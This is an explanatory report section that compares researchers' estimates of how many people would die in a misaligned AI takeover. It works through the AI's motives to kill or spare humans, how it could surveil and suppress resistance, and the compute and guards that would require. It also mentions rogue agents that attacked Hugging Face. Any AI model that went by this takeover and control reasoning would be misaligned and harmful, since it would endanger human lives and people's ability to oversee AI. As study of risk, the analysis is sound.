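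A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. People spend much more than that on protecting the environment and, Christiano noted, even on treating fictional characters well. He thought an AI could easily care at least that much, one way or the other, about the civilisation that made it. If so, small preferences about people would matter more than the resources it would gain by killing them.

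Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that did not care about people at all. He believed that making an AI care even slightly would be almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but expected it to replace people with improved copies, which he would still count as killing the originals. He did not rule out a small future for humanity somewhere, such as in a zoo kept by aliens who had bought people's stored minds.

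Christiano and Soares therefore disagree mostly about what an AI would want. Christiano accepts that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win. He also worries about several AIs fighting each other, because an AI that saved a few days by ignoring human survival could take a much larger share of everything. Soares doubts that such fights would last long. One commenter points out that European colonial powers fought one another constantly and still conquered other peoples.

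### How Greenblatt reaches 50 per cent

In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 per cent of people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 per cent. The first figure is an average over all possible outcomes, so it could combine some where everyone dies with others where hardly anyone does. He counts some drastic changes to people as death, such as rewiring their brains without their consent.

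Greenblatt gives the most weight to industrial expansion as a cause of death. AI systems might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials, and people would die unless the AIs protected them. He thinks that protecting them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. He estimates an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to do it.

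He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be impatient, or be racing one another too hard to stop. They might also never get round to protecting people, since human organisations are bad at doing tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. That leaves a 68 per cent chance that people are protected (0.85 × 0.8). Greenblatt raises this a little because the motive might be large, or the AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

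An AI might protect people because of its own preferences or someone else's. Greenblatt thinks aliens might offer an AI something in return for keeping people alive. He also thinks the reason could be *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what they predict the other would want, in the hope that the other is doing the same.

In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gave separate figures for these sources. He thought there was a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those chances were independent, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one source would work (1 − 0.65 ×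 0.25), close to his original 85 per cent. Anyone who finds trade with unknown aliens too speculative is left with 35 per cent and should expect many more deaths than Greenblatt does. By then he had become more pessimistic, and put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at about 35 per cent.

The other two causes involve killing people on purpose. An AI might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounted to killing them, because training had given it odd preferences about humans. Or it might kill people to help it take or keep power.

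| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% of people die in expectation |
| Active wish to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Killing that helps the takeover | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die from all causes combined. Expected deaths are therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent of people.

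### Would a little caring be enough?

Several readers thought Greenblatt had assumed too easily that an AI that cared slightly about people would use a small share of its resources on them. One gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe would include whole galaxies, and an AI might always prefer to use them for something else. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that would make most people refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for an extra galaxy, however much they could do with it. He thought AIs could plausibly have some of the same restraint.

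Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Soares think an AI would leave people alive only if it cared about them in exactly the right way. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Discussing the book with Mounk in the magazine Persuasion, Soares said that the most likely result of building superintelligence was "literally everybody on the planet dying". MIRI says that its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act aggressively and soon. This is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25 per cent, which assumes a takeover, because MIRI's figure also accounts for the chance that nobody builds such an AI or that it does not take over. If MIRI's research leaders also assumed a takeover, their figure would have to be at least as high.

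*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, responds to the hope that an AI would show people a little kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people who love nature might still, if they had the power, remove mosquitoes that kill children or parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit them to suit its other preferences. It might decide that all living things count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might grant everyone's wishes, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many ways there are to care a little about people, and they doubt that an AI would care even that much.

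This is a better argument against people flourishing after a takeover than against people surviving one. Greenblatt agrees that people would lose nearly all of the future even if they survived. An AI that kept people in a shelter while it tore up the planet outside might meet his standard for keeping them alive, but it would still have disabled them in this report's terms. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a terrarium of happy humans is unlikely, because an AI with strange goals would have many other uses for the space.

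### Levin's higher estimate

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong in 2026, expected a takeover to kill about 89 per cent of people. He thought a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone.

He gave probabilities for three outcomes of superintelligence in general, including cases where it never takes over. He put the chance of extinction, or of a tiny number of people surviving in something like a zoo, at 29 per cent. He gave an 8 per cent chance that it would kill between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it would kill fewer than 1 per cent. Levin does not explain how he gets 89 per cent from these figures, but the sum works if only the first two outcomes are takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89 per cent.

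The calculation would then leave out any takeover in which almost nobody died. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent (33 ÷ 47). Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from how likely they each think it is that an AI could take power without killing many people.

Levin gives two reasons to doubt that there would be much middle ground. He expects people to fight back desperately if they see the oceans about to boil, which would give an AI a new reason to kill them. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and that deaths then rise very suddenly. Both points apply to an AI that disables people and then ruins their surroundings. They apply less to one that leaves people somewhere livable. Even if hospitals and armies collapsed, there would still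 be scattered survivors, who make extinction hard.

Levin's comparison with air crashes is less persuasive. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. He concludes that only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill around half of humanity. But an AI, unlike anyone aboard a crashing aircraft, might choose how many people die, and might stop when the survivors could no longer threaten it.

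Levin also expects some AIs to behave irrationally, perhaps by deciding to kill everyone even at great risk to themselves. He says that AI systems that defy people today have usually lapsed into hallucination or a malicious persona. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 do not fit that description well, since they worked together for days, apparently towards a definite purpose. If Levin is right about future systems, though, an argument that an AI would lose little by sparing people would not be very reassuring.

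All of these figures are judgements, since there has been no AI takeover to measure. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and thinks moderate disagreement over the numbers should not change what anyone does, because a takeover would be terrible even if most people lived. The numbers are most useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about.

### Why might a weaker AI kill more people?

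People might pose almost no threat to a very powerful AI. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation of AIs could keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion, using less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that had only just won would have a much smaller advantage over people. Greenblatt therefore expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, both to win and to keep control afterwards.

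Suppose killing everyone would raise an AI's chance of keeping power from 80 to 95 per cent. Very roughly, it would spare people only if it valued their survival at more than 15 per cent of everything it hoped to gain by winning. If its chance were already 99.9999 per cent, killing them could add at most one part in a million, so valuing their survival at about a millionth of that gain would be enough for it to spare them. A slight concern for people might therefore keep a secure AI from letting its factories kill them, but it would not stop an AI that saw them as a serious threat to its power.

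This calculation leaves out the risk that an attack might fail and turn people who had been tolerating the AI against it. Greenblatt notes that an AI may also want to keep human allies for a while, and those allies might leave if it began killing people. In his example, *AI 2027*, killing people makes almost no difference to Agent-5's hold on power by the time it does so. Mass killing at any earlier point would have provoked a response, while Agent-5 could wait and grow stronger.

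Greenblatt also finds it reassuring that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. A commenter objected that people who seize a government want people to rule over, whereas an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off oil or minerals need very few of their citizens, yet their coups are still often bloodless. Another commenter replied that mass murder would bring sanctions on those exports, and that an AI with no need to trade would not worry about this.

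The objection is a good one about control after the takeover. But coup leaders also avoid bloodshed because shooting makes soldiers who are waiting to see who wins more likely to resist. An AI would have the same reason to avoid killing as long as some people could still stop it and had not yet decided to try.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that the need for human workers also protects people from a weak AI, which would risk destroying itself if it killed them too soon. On this reasoning, the most dangerous AI would be moderately strong, able to do without people but not yet safe from them. A weaker AI would endanger its own power supply by killing people, and a much stronger one would have less reason to care whether they lived.

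Competition could push a weak AI towards killing sooner. Greenblatt notes that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. If each of 20 AIs independently had a 5 per cent chance of being in that position, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one was (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attack by such an AI might kill a great many people even if the takeover failed.

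### The cost of watching everyone

Soares's claim that killing people is easier than watching them depends partly on how much watching an AI could do with its computing power. In a forum discussion, one participant imagined a model that took over with only the computing power that had trained it. He estimated that it could process about 10¹⁶ tokens in six months. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

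Split among 8.2 billion people, that is about 1.2 million tokens each over the six months, or 6,700 a day, which is roughly 5,000 words. A talkative adult may say 15,000 words a day, so the AI could follow perhaps a third of what such a person said, and nothing they read, wrote or did. It would also have no capacity left to run factories or fight. If it watched only one person in ten, it would have 67,000 tokens a day for each, or about 50,000 words, enough to cover everything most of them said and much of what they typed.

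The smaller allowance might still work well against a large conspiracy, because building a superintelligence would take many people and many meetings. If plotters met 50 times and the AI listened to a random 5 per cent of conversations, it would have a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one meeting (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). It could also use simple software to discard everyday talk, and give most of its attention to engineers, soldiers and anyone with a stock of computer chips.

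However, an AI that listened to people's meetings could still miss a plot against it. The people with most to hide would speak in code, write by hand or leave their phones at home. Somebody planning alone to cut a power line might never mention it. Even if the AI read every word of a plan, it might not find the plan suspicious if it had never thought of the idea itself. In the same discussion, a sceptic pointed out that prisoners escape from buildings designed to hold them, where the guards control almost everything they can touch. Like the inspectors in Iraq, an AI that found no plot could not conclude that none existed.

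Watching people would take a much smaller share of the AI's resources as it grew. One commenter on Soares's post argued that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what people get from food. Karnofsky's figures for present-day chips give this some support, since they imply that a single human-level copy would need about 140 watts, while a human body runs on about 100. But one copy for each of 8.2 billion people would need more than 1,100 gigawatts, about a third of all the electricity the world now generates. A long-established AI civilisation might easily spare that much electricity, but an AI could not do so in the first six months after taking over, when it would have most to fear.

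Somebody would also have to act on what the AI heard. Suppose its software wrongly suspected one person in 10,000 each day, leading to 820,000 visits a day to innocent people. If each visit took two guards two hours, the AI would need about 410,000 guards working eight-hour shifts, far fewer than the 164 million needed to occupy the world at the ratio once suggested for Iraq. If it wrongly suspected one person in 100 each day, it would need 41 million guards, more than all the police in the world. Robots could work longer shifts, but the roughly 55,000 humanoids that factories will probably ship this year would be too few in either case.

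An AI could make fewer visits by killing suspects from the air, but it would kill mostly innocent people and give everyone else a reason to hide from it or fight. It could also rely on fear, since people who never knew when it was listening might give up plotting even if it seldom was. That would be coercion in Schelling's sense. An AI that relied on it would be governing people, though perhaps with only one law, a ban on building or attacking AI that it might have to enforce for centuries.

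Soares thinks killing people would probably also be easier than building everything to withstand whatever they might make next. A commenter on his post suggested destroying people's technology instead. People are biologically much the same as they were 200,000 years ago, and without power stations or chip factories, eight billion of them could not soon build a rival AI. The AI could ignore most conversations and look for things that are hard to hide, such as working power stations and chip factories. It would have to keep looking, and attack again whenever people had rebuilt enough to threaten it. It would not need to kill anyone for its own safety, but most people depend on that technology for food and clean water, so billions might die anyway.
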